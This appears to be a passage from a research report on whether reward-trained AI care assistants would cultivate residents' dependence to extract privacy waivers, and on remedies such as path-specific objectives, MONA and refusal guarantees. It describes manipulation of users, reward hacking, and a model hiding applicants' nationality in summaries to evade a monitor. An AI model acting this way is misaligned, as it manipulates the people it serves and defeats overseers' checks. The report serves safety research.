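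Meta responded with the choice between tracking and a subscription. In April 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national privacy regulators, advised that large platforms offering only those two options would usually not obtain valid consent. A year later, the European Commission fined Meta €200 million over the same choice under the Digital Markets Act, a separate law on dominant platforms. In December 2025, Meta agreed to give EU users another option, with ads that are less personalised, from January 2026.

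In these decisions, dependence alone does not void consent. The court and the regulators looked mainly at what happens to people who refuse, and they placed the burden of proof on the company. Both features would help in the care town, where an assistant would lose the waiver if it could not show that it still ran errands for residents who refused. But market dominance is different from personal dependence. A resident can depend completely on an assistant with a tiny market share, and she may keep signing waivers because she trusts it, long after refusing has become painless.

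The EU's AI Act has a rule that fits the care town more closely. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies if the system has the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Because the effect is enough, nobody has to prove intent. An elderly resident might be covered, but a healthy 45-year-old who is merely out of the habit of managing without the assistant probably would not be. It may also be hard to show significant harm when the main result of a waiver is shorter waits for everyone else.

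The right to withdraw also has limits, because withdrawing consent doesn't erase what hospital staff have already read in a file. Pistilli and Trevelin describe a similar problem with training data, whose influence is very hard to remove from a finished model. If a court voids a waiver after the assistant has acted on it, the resident may get compensation, but the other residents keep the benefit, and it still counts toward the assistant's score.

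### A test becomes a target

Rules about when pressure excuses an act or voids an agreement change the incentive to apply pressure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point about people who harm others under threat. If the law readily excuses them, they have more reason to give in, so threats become more useful. Leniency toward people who sign waivers under pressure has the opposite effect, because if the waiver is void, the assistant doesn't get the permission it was trying to get.

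The two-period model shows how often the test would have to work. Suppose it voids a share x of the waivers that dependent residents sign. With g at 0.9, cultivating a resident and then asking is worth 63(1 − x) − 20, while asking at once is worth 10. Cultivation stops paying when

63(1 − x) − 20 < 10, or x > 33/63 ≈ 0.52.

So the test has to void more than 52 percent of waivers from dependent people. The required share is higher under other plausible assumptions.

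| Change to the model | Share of dependent residents' waivers the test must void |
|---|---|
| None | 52% |
| The test voids the same share of early waivers by mistake | 62% |
| The assistant asks first and cultivates only those who refuse | 67% |
| The waiver is worth 1,000 instead of 100 | 81% |
| Building reliance earns 5 instead of costing 20 | 92% |

The 52 percent includes waivers the council would want to keep. Of every hundred dependent residents, 70 sign, and ten of those 70 would have signed anyway. A test that never voided those ten waivers would have to void 61 percent of the other 60.

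A high average catch rate may also mislead. Suppose a test voids 80 percent of the waivers residents sign for fear of losing help, but only 20 percent of those they sign out of trust. Cultivation through fear persuades 70 percent of residents and cultivation through trust persuades 50 percent, and either one takes 20 off the assistant's payoff. Without the test, fear is worth 43 to the assistant and trust 25. With it, fear is worth −7 and trust 16, which still beats asking at once. If the council had measured its test on the waivers people were signing before the test began, it would have found a catch rate of 80 percent, well above the 52 percent it needed. The assistant would then have switched to cultivating trust, which produces waivers the test usually misses.

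Checklists can have the same problem. *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (Singh, 2022) lists criteria for valid consent that software agents might reason about. The person must communicate her consent, act without coercion, have true beliefs, be mentally fit and pay attention, and the party receiving consent must not mislead or subjugate her. Some of these criteria are much easier to check than others, and a council would probably turn the difficult ones into something it could record.

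| What the council could check | Dependence it would miss |
|---|---|
| The assistant never ties a service to a waiver | Residents who fear losing help although nobody has mentioned it |
| Another provider is available | A provider that residents no longer know how to use |
| She waited a week before signing | Trust built up over a year |
| She can explain what she is giving up | Having nowhere else to go, or no longer minding |

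If training rewards only waivers that pass a test for being freely given, it will reinforce whatever kinds of dependence produce passing waivers. The booking model of Williams and colleagues and the counselling model of Baldo and colleagues similarly moved to other exploits when researchers filtered out or penalised earlier ones. Neither experiment involved consent, so they are evidence of how training responds to a filter, but not of how often a test for free waivers would fail.

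A perfect test would count a waiver only if the resident would have signed it had she never become dependent. It would void 60 of every 70 waivers from dependent residents, which would make cultivating dependence pointless. But nobody can observe what she would have done in that case.

The council could instead refuse every waiver from anyone it classed as dependent. It would then need a measure of dependence, such as the share of a person's errands that the assistant handles. If the limit were 80 percent, the assistant could bring someone down to 75 percent by no longer doing her shopping, which anyone can do, while still handling her medicine. The council would then accept her waivers, though she would be no freer to refuse the assistant's requests. A neighbour at 85 percent who wanted her new pharmacist to see her old prescriptions could no longer give permission.

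## Which changes to the AI or its setting would remove the incentive?

A test for free waivers applies only after a resident has signed. Designers could act earlier by changing what earns the assistant reward, which waivers it can get, or what residents lose by refusing. In the two-period model at g = 0.9, cultivating a resident and then asking is worth 43 to the assistant, while asking at once is worth 10. If a dependent resident's chance of signing fell from 70 percent to a third, cultivating first would also be worth only 10. So a remedy can remove the incentive even if dependence still has some effect on what people sign.

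### Giving no credit for dependence

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call parts of the world "delicate" if they are hard to write a reward for and easy to damage on purpose, and suggest political beliefs as an example. Dependence is also delicate. Some residents are better off relying on the assistant, and nobody could specify the right amount of reliance for each of them.

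Ordinary training credits an action with all the reward that follows from it. A path-specific objective leaves out the reward that an action earns by changing the delicate variable. To calculate this objective, the designers choose a default action and estimate how the variable would have developed if the system had taken it. They then work out what the actual action would have earned if the variable had developed that way. In a causal influence diagram, this cuts every path from the action to the reward through the variable, so the system has no control incentive on the variable.

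Suppose the town's designers protect dependence in this way and set the default to the resident staying independent. The calculation then keeps her chance of signing at 10 percent, however many errands the assistant takes over. Cultivating dependence before asking is worth 0.9 × 10 − 20 = −11, so the assistant asks at once.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1, and the short way would earn 10, but a person is blocking it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. The path-specific agent takes the long way, because it calculates as if the person will stay there whatever it does. But if the person falls into the river by accident, it takes the short way.

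The care assistant would likewise have no reason to make residents dependent, but if ordinary good service had already done so, it could still ask them for waivers and expect 70 percent to sign. It might even gain by waiting. If the default is good service that makes residents dependent within a period anyway, waiting and then asking is worth 63. Farquhar and colleagues also describe a cruder default, which holds the variable, here dependence, at its present value. Waiting is then worth 9 and asking at once is worth 10, so the cruder default works better here.

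Farquhar and colleagues tested path-specific objectives in Krueger and colleagues' news simulation, using them to remove the recommender's incentive to change users' interests. Those interests drifted more slowly, the recommender stayed about as accurate, and training took less than 15 percent longer. The interests still drifted because the simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw, even when the recommendations were random. Since a system can change people without an incentive to do so, Farquhar and colleagues recommend their method only for variables that are unlikely to be harmed by influence the system has no incentive to exert. Dependence does not meet that condition, because an assistant that only tries to answer quickly can still put the nurse's line out of use.

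The experiment left users' loyalty unprotected, on the assumption that a recommender may fairly build loyalty through good service. Loyalty changed about as fast as before. In the simulation, loyalty determines how often users are active, so it is close to reliance. If the care town copied this choice, it would protect residents' opinions about privacy, but the AI could still increase their reliance to get a signature.

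Farquhar and colleagues also corrected the score that decided which versions of the recommender to copy. The town's developers would have to do the same, because keeping the versions of the AI that produced the highest total wellbeing would restore the incentive to make people dependent.

The main practical difficulty is the calculation, because beyond a single step, experiments alone cannot show what reward an action would have brought if dependence had developed differently. Designers need a simulator or further assumptions, and they also need a way to measure dependence.

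Designers could avoid measuring dependence by not rewarding the assistant for getting a waiver signed. The assistant would still use any waiver already in force, but it would have no reason to build dependence for the sake of waivers, or to wait for it to develop. This would close all three channels, because leverage, trust and preference help the assistant only if they produce a signature. Signatures are also easy to observe. The disadvantage is that the assistant would have no reason to explain a useful waiver to anyone, so somebody else would have to do it.

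### Penalties and limits on change

A penalty for making people dependent is simpler to describe. In the two-period model, a penalty above 33 makes it better for the AI to ask at once. But if the waiver is worth 1,000, the penalty must exceed 510. A fixed penalty therefore protects a person least when other people have most to gain from her waiver, which is the weakness that side constraints are supposed to avoid.

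A penalty can also discourage good service. If the assistant loses reward whenever a resident comes to rely on it, it may get more reward by answering the phone slowly. Designers can soften this by penalising only change beyond a baseline, but they have to choose the baseline. In their recommender simulations, Carroll and colleagues used both the user's original preferences and the preferences a random feed would have produced. They warn that a system judged only by the original preferences would try to keep people as they were. They also expect their approach to penalise some harmless changes, because nobody can list them all in advance. For example, a resident recovering from a stroke will need more help whether or not the town has an assistant. A penalty on any increase in reliance over her first week would discourage the assistant from giving her that help.

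In their later work on changing preferences, Carroll and colleagues considered a strict limit under which the AI maximises real-time reward, but only among policies that let people's cognitive states develop exactly as they would if it did nothing. No reward justifies an exception, however valuable a waiver would be. But in most of their examples, the only optimal policy under this limit is to do nothing. Even a care assistant that reliably sends the nurse would violate it, because people would come to trust the assistant, and trust is part of their cognitive state. Carroll and colleagues also note that influence may be the main benefit of a tutoring or therapy program.

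The same limit could miss the leverage channel, which can work without changing anyone's beliefs or values. To cover it, the town would have to add the available alternatives to the list of things that must develop naturally. That would make the limit even stricter, because any popular service draws people away from the others.

### Short horizons with an overseer's foresight

An assistant trained only on immediate reward isn't rewarded for actions that lead to a signed waiver next year, but it also isn't rewarded for booking a check-up that prevents an illness next year. Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) keeps some of the benefits of planning by rewarding each action based on its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how much it will help later. The assistant can learn to book the check-up because the overseer understands why it is useful, but training gives it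 no reason to learn a long plan whose early steps look pointless to the overseer.

In one of the experiments, as in the care assistant's plan, an early step looks harmless and helps only when combined with a later one. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from its own summary. The researchers set up the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to encode the nationality in its summaries, for instance by describing the same finances more doubtfully for some applicants. Under MONA it did not, and it scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality.

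The protection failed when the overseer's approval depended on results. In one version, a frozen copy of the model made the final decision, and its score served as the approval for the summary. The model being trained soon learned to pass the nationality to the frozen copy. The town would recreate this problem if it judged January's calls by whether residents signed waivers in August. Asking experts for predictions may not be safe either. If they foresee that dependent residents will sign useful waivers, they may give high marks to calls that build dependence without ever mentioning dependence.

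*MONA* does not prevent misbehaviour that earns reward within a single step, such as pressing a resident who is already dependent to sign. The assistant would also have an incentive to make its actions look more useful to the overseer than they are. A language model may also have learned a habit of long-term planning in earlier training, which a short horizon does not remove.

The method is also harder to use when the overseer is another model. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) tried this in a small grid world where an agent should push one box into a hole but can score twice by blocking a camera.

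| Training | Blocked the camera to score twice | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0% | 11.9% |

The top two rows come from data released with the original experiment. Heath's own runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. The agent with learned approval had probably trained too little to learn to do the task or to cheat at it, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

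### Limits on what people can waive, and when

If nobody can waive a right, making people dependent cannot produce a waiver of it. A complete ban on waivers closes all three channels, but it also prevents people from agreeing for good reasons, as the patient with a tumour does. It therefore suits rights that people seldom have a good reason to give up.

The town could instead limit how much any one waiver permits. With the model's other numbers unchanged, cultivation is no longer worthwhile when a waiver is worth less than about 38. A waiver that covers one prescription might be worth less than that. But one round of cultivation can produce many narrow waivers. If the assistant needs two from the same resident, worth 30 each, cultivating her and then asking for both is worth about 18, while asking for both without cultivating her is worth 6.

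Residents could also decide which waivers to give when they join, after which nobody may ask again. The assistant would then be unable to get more waivers by making residents dependent on it. The rule needs to forbid later requests entirely, because an assistant that may ask again will try to make the people who refuse dependent.

However, this holds people to decisions they made when they knew least about the service. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who tells her AI assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food and later tries to order some. It is not obvious which request the assistant should obey. A resident who refuses to share her file on joining, and then develops a heart condition, has a much better reason than Alice to change her mind. The town could let a new diagnosis reopen the question, as long as the assistant has no say in what counts as one.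 It would also need to check that people are independent when they join, because they may already depend on the company that runs the assistant if it also runs their phones and their bank.

A cooling-off period lets a resident cancel a waiver before it takes effect. This helps if she signed during a crisis or without reading, because she may see things differently a week later. It helps less with dependence, which fades more slowly. Under the earlier assumption that reliance falls by 5 percent a month once cultivation stops, a month's wait lowers the chance that she still agrees from 70 to 67 percent, and the chance takes a little over a year and a half to fall below a third. Even that decline requires the assistant to stop cultivating her during the wait, when it has the most reason to continue.

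The right to withdraw a waiver at any time lasts longer than a cooling-off period, and it makes the waiver less valuable to the assistant. But it also gives the assistant a reason to keep the user dependent, so it protects her best when she can get help elsewhere.

### Who makes the request

An independent office, rather than the assistant, could explain each waiver and collect the answer. Its staff would earn the same whether or not people sign. A resident who trusts the assistant completely might still read the office's letter carefully, and she would be less likely to mistake it for another appointment to confirm. This would mainly make it harder for the assistant to use her trust to get a waiver. If she fears losing her medicine deliveries if she refuses, she will have the same fear when the office writes to her.

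The assistant still has a stake in her answer. Unless its training gives no credit for signatures, it can gain by making her dependent before the letter arrives. The office itself has no stake, but its staff may have one if they live in the town, since shorter waits would benefit them and their families. Staff from elsewhere would be more neutral.

Kasirzadeh and Evans suggest a related division of labour for recommenders. One part of the system would represent the user, and other parts would represent creators or society. Only the others would use reinforcement learning, so the user's part would gain no long-term reward by changing her. The care town could similarly keep reinforcement learning out of the part that decides when to send a request, but this would not be enough if the part that books visits still earned reward from the signatures.

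### Making it safe to refuse

Guaranteeing people service whether or not they grant a waiver removes the leverage the AI would gain from their dependence. To make the guarantee credible, the town could keep waiver records from the system that books visits and deliveries, so that the system could not treat people differently for refusing. Some features would still get worse after a refusal because they need the withheld data, so the town would have to provide substitutes, such as a visit from the pharmacist to check a new prescription.

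If leverage were the only reason dependent people sign, the guarantee would lower their chance of signing back to 10 percent. Trust and preference may keep it higher, for instance at 40 percent. The next table compares these cases. In the last two rows, the independent office also explains the waiver to everyone and persuades 40 percent of the residents who don't depend on the assistant to sign. This takes no effort from the assistant.

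| Change to the town | Ask at once | Cultivate, then ask |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 43 |
| Guarantee, and dependence no longer affects signing | 10 | −11 |
| Guarantee, but 40% of dependent residents still sign | 10 | 16 |
| Office, no guarantee | 40 | 43 |
| Office and guarantee, 40% of dependent residents sign | 40 | 16 |

In the third row, the guarantee removes half of the 60-point rise in signing, but the assistant still gains by making people dependent. Adding the office removes that gain, because a clear explanation persuades many people early and dependence then adds few signatures. This result depends on the waiver being reasonable. If a good explanation persuades nobody, adding the office doesn't change the assistant's incentive.

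A guarantee can also increase reliance, because it makes relying on the assistant less risky. It does not protect people if the whole service fails or is ended for everyone, so they need other providers for those cases.

Data portability, the ability to take one's records and settings to another service, makes switching easier. The dependent resident in the earlier example might expect to lose only 4 by refusing, instead of 8, if a second provider could take over her schedule within a day. That is less than the 7 she expected to lose by signing, so she would refuse. But moving the data means giving a copy to another company, which may ask for waivers of its own. Portability also doesn't help a resident who has no other provider to switch to.

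So the town would have to keep alternatives open even when few people use them. It could pay for the nurse's line out of taxes and send one booking in five through it, so that residents and nurses both stay in practice. Unlike the changes to the assistant's objective, this reduces dependence itself, whatever its cause. Some bookings will take longer, however. An assistant scored on total wellbeing would count those delays as losses and might try to route bookings around the nurse, so the town should not let the assistant control the routing.

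Leaving should not require a conversation with the assistant either. A resident of the care town could cancel at the council office instead. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), an interview study on language models as a source of mental health support, describes how chatbots can discourage people from leaving. One participant had begun to avoid character chatbot platforms after learning about the chatbots' manipulative goodbyes. When a system makes people hesitate to leave, the study notes, the effort of ending the conversation falls on users who may already be emotionally invested.

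### A test for cultivation

Researchers could test whether any of these remedies is needed by training four copies of the same assistant, each in its own simulated town. In two towns, a signed waiver lets the assistant share the file. In the other two, residents still sign or refuse, but a signature permits nothing. In one town of each pair, the assistant's behaviour can change how much residents rely on it, while in the other, reliance follows a fixed course. Kasirzadeh and Evans' definition of exploiting user tampering already compares users who can change with users who stay fixed. Also varying whether waivers have any effect would distinguish making people dependent to get waivers from making them dependent for other reasons.

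After training, the researchers would put all four copies in the same town, where people's reliance on the AI can change, and compare how each copy behaves before it asks for a waiver. Suppose they measure the share of errands each copy takes over and get these results.

| Training | Reliance could change | Reliance was fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Waivers usable | 80% | 55% |
| Waivers unusable | 60% | 50% |

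Making waivers usable adds 20 points when reliance can change and 5 when it is fixed. Those 5 points may arise because shared files make errands easier to do well. The other 15 appear only when the assistant can both change reliance and use the waivers that follow, so they are the best estimate of how much it builds reliance to get waivers. Another 10 points appear when reliance can change but waivers are useless, and these come from other rewards for reliance, such as more frequent use. The last 50 points are service that is rewarded even when reliance is fixed and waivers are useless.

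The four copies have to be as similar as possible in everything else. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026) shows how to match their rewards. Schulz trained two copies of a small language model on the same rewards, but only one copy's rewards depended on its answers. In the care experiment, a copy with useless waivers could receive the same extra reward as its partner, at the same times, whatever its own residents signed. Schulz also found that the copy with control over its rewards later learned a new task faster, and that ordinary tests need not reveal the difference. An assistant with usable waivers might therefore get better at everything sooner, including the kind of service that people come to rely on, so researchers should keep training until the behaviour of all four copies has settled.

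Existing work offers several ways to measure the result. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recommends tracking how reliance develops over a conversation and what happens to users later. *CoMPASS* (2026), a test of how chatbots respond to one-sided attachment, treats dependency separately from emotional attachment. It counts people as dependent when they hand decisions to the model or use it in place of human relationships. Because a second language model deliberately plays a user who becomes more dependent, the test measures whether a chatbot goes along with dependence rather than whether it creates it.

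Recent evaluations resemble parts of the care experiment. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) varied how strongly a model sought a relationship with people and measured how much they relied on it. This is similar to making reliance changeable, but the model had no waiver to gain. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measured how often a model tried to manipulate people separately from how well it succeeded. The care experiment also needs to measure attempts and success separately, because an assistant could learn to cultivate dependence but do it badly.

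In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026), language models played a game in which they pledged tokens to a common pool. An agent assigned the role of manipulator began by privately messaging the other players to build their trust. Building trust first fits the pattern this report asks about, but the experimenters had assigned the role. Yue and colleagues also changed their models' instructions rather than the training reward. None of these experiments trained a system whose reward depended on getting waivers.

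Researchers could also use the four-town experiment to test the two-period model by setting g at 0.9, allowing one request per resident, and varying how likely dependent residents are to sign. With the model's other numbers, the 15 extra points should appear only when that chance is above a third. If they appear at lower chances, dependence benefits the assistant in some way that the model leaves out. If they never appear, even at 70 percent, the assistant has failed to learn a plan that would have benefited it.
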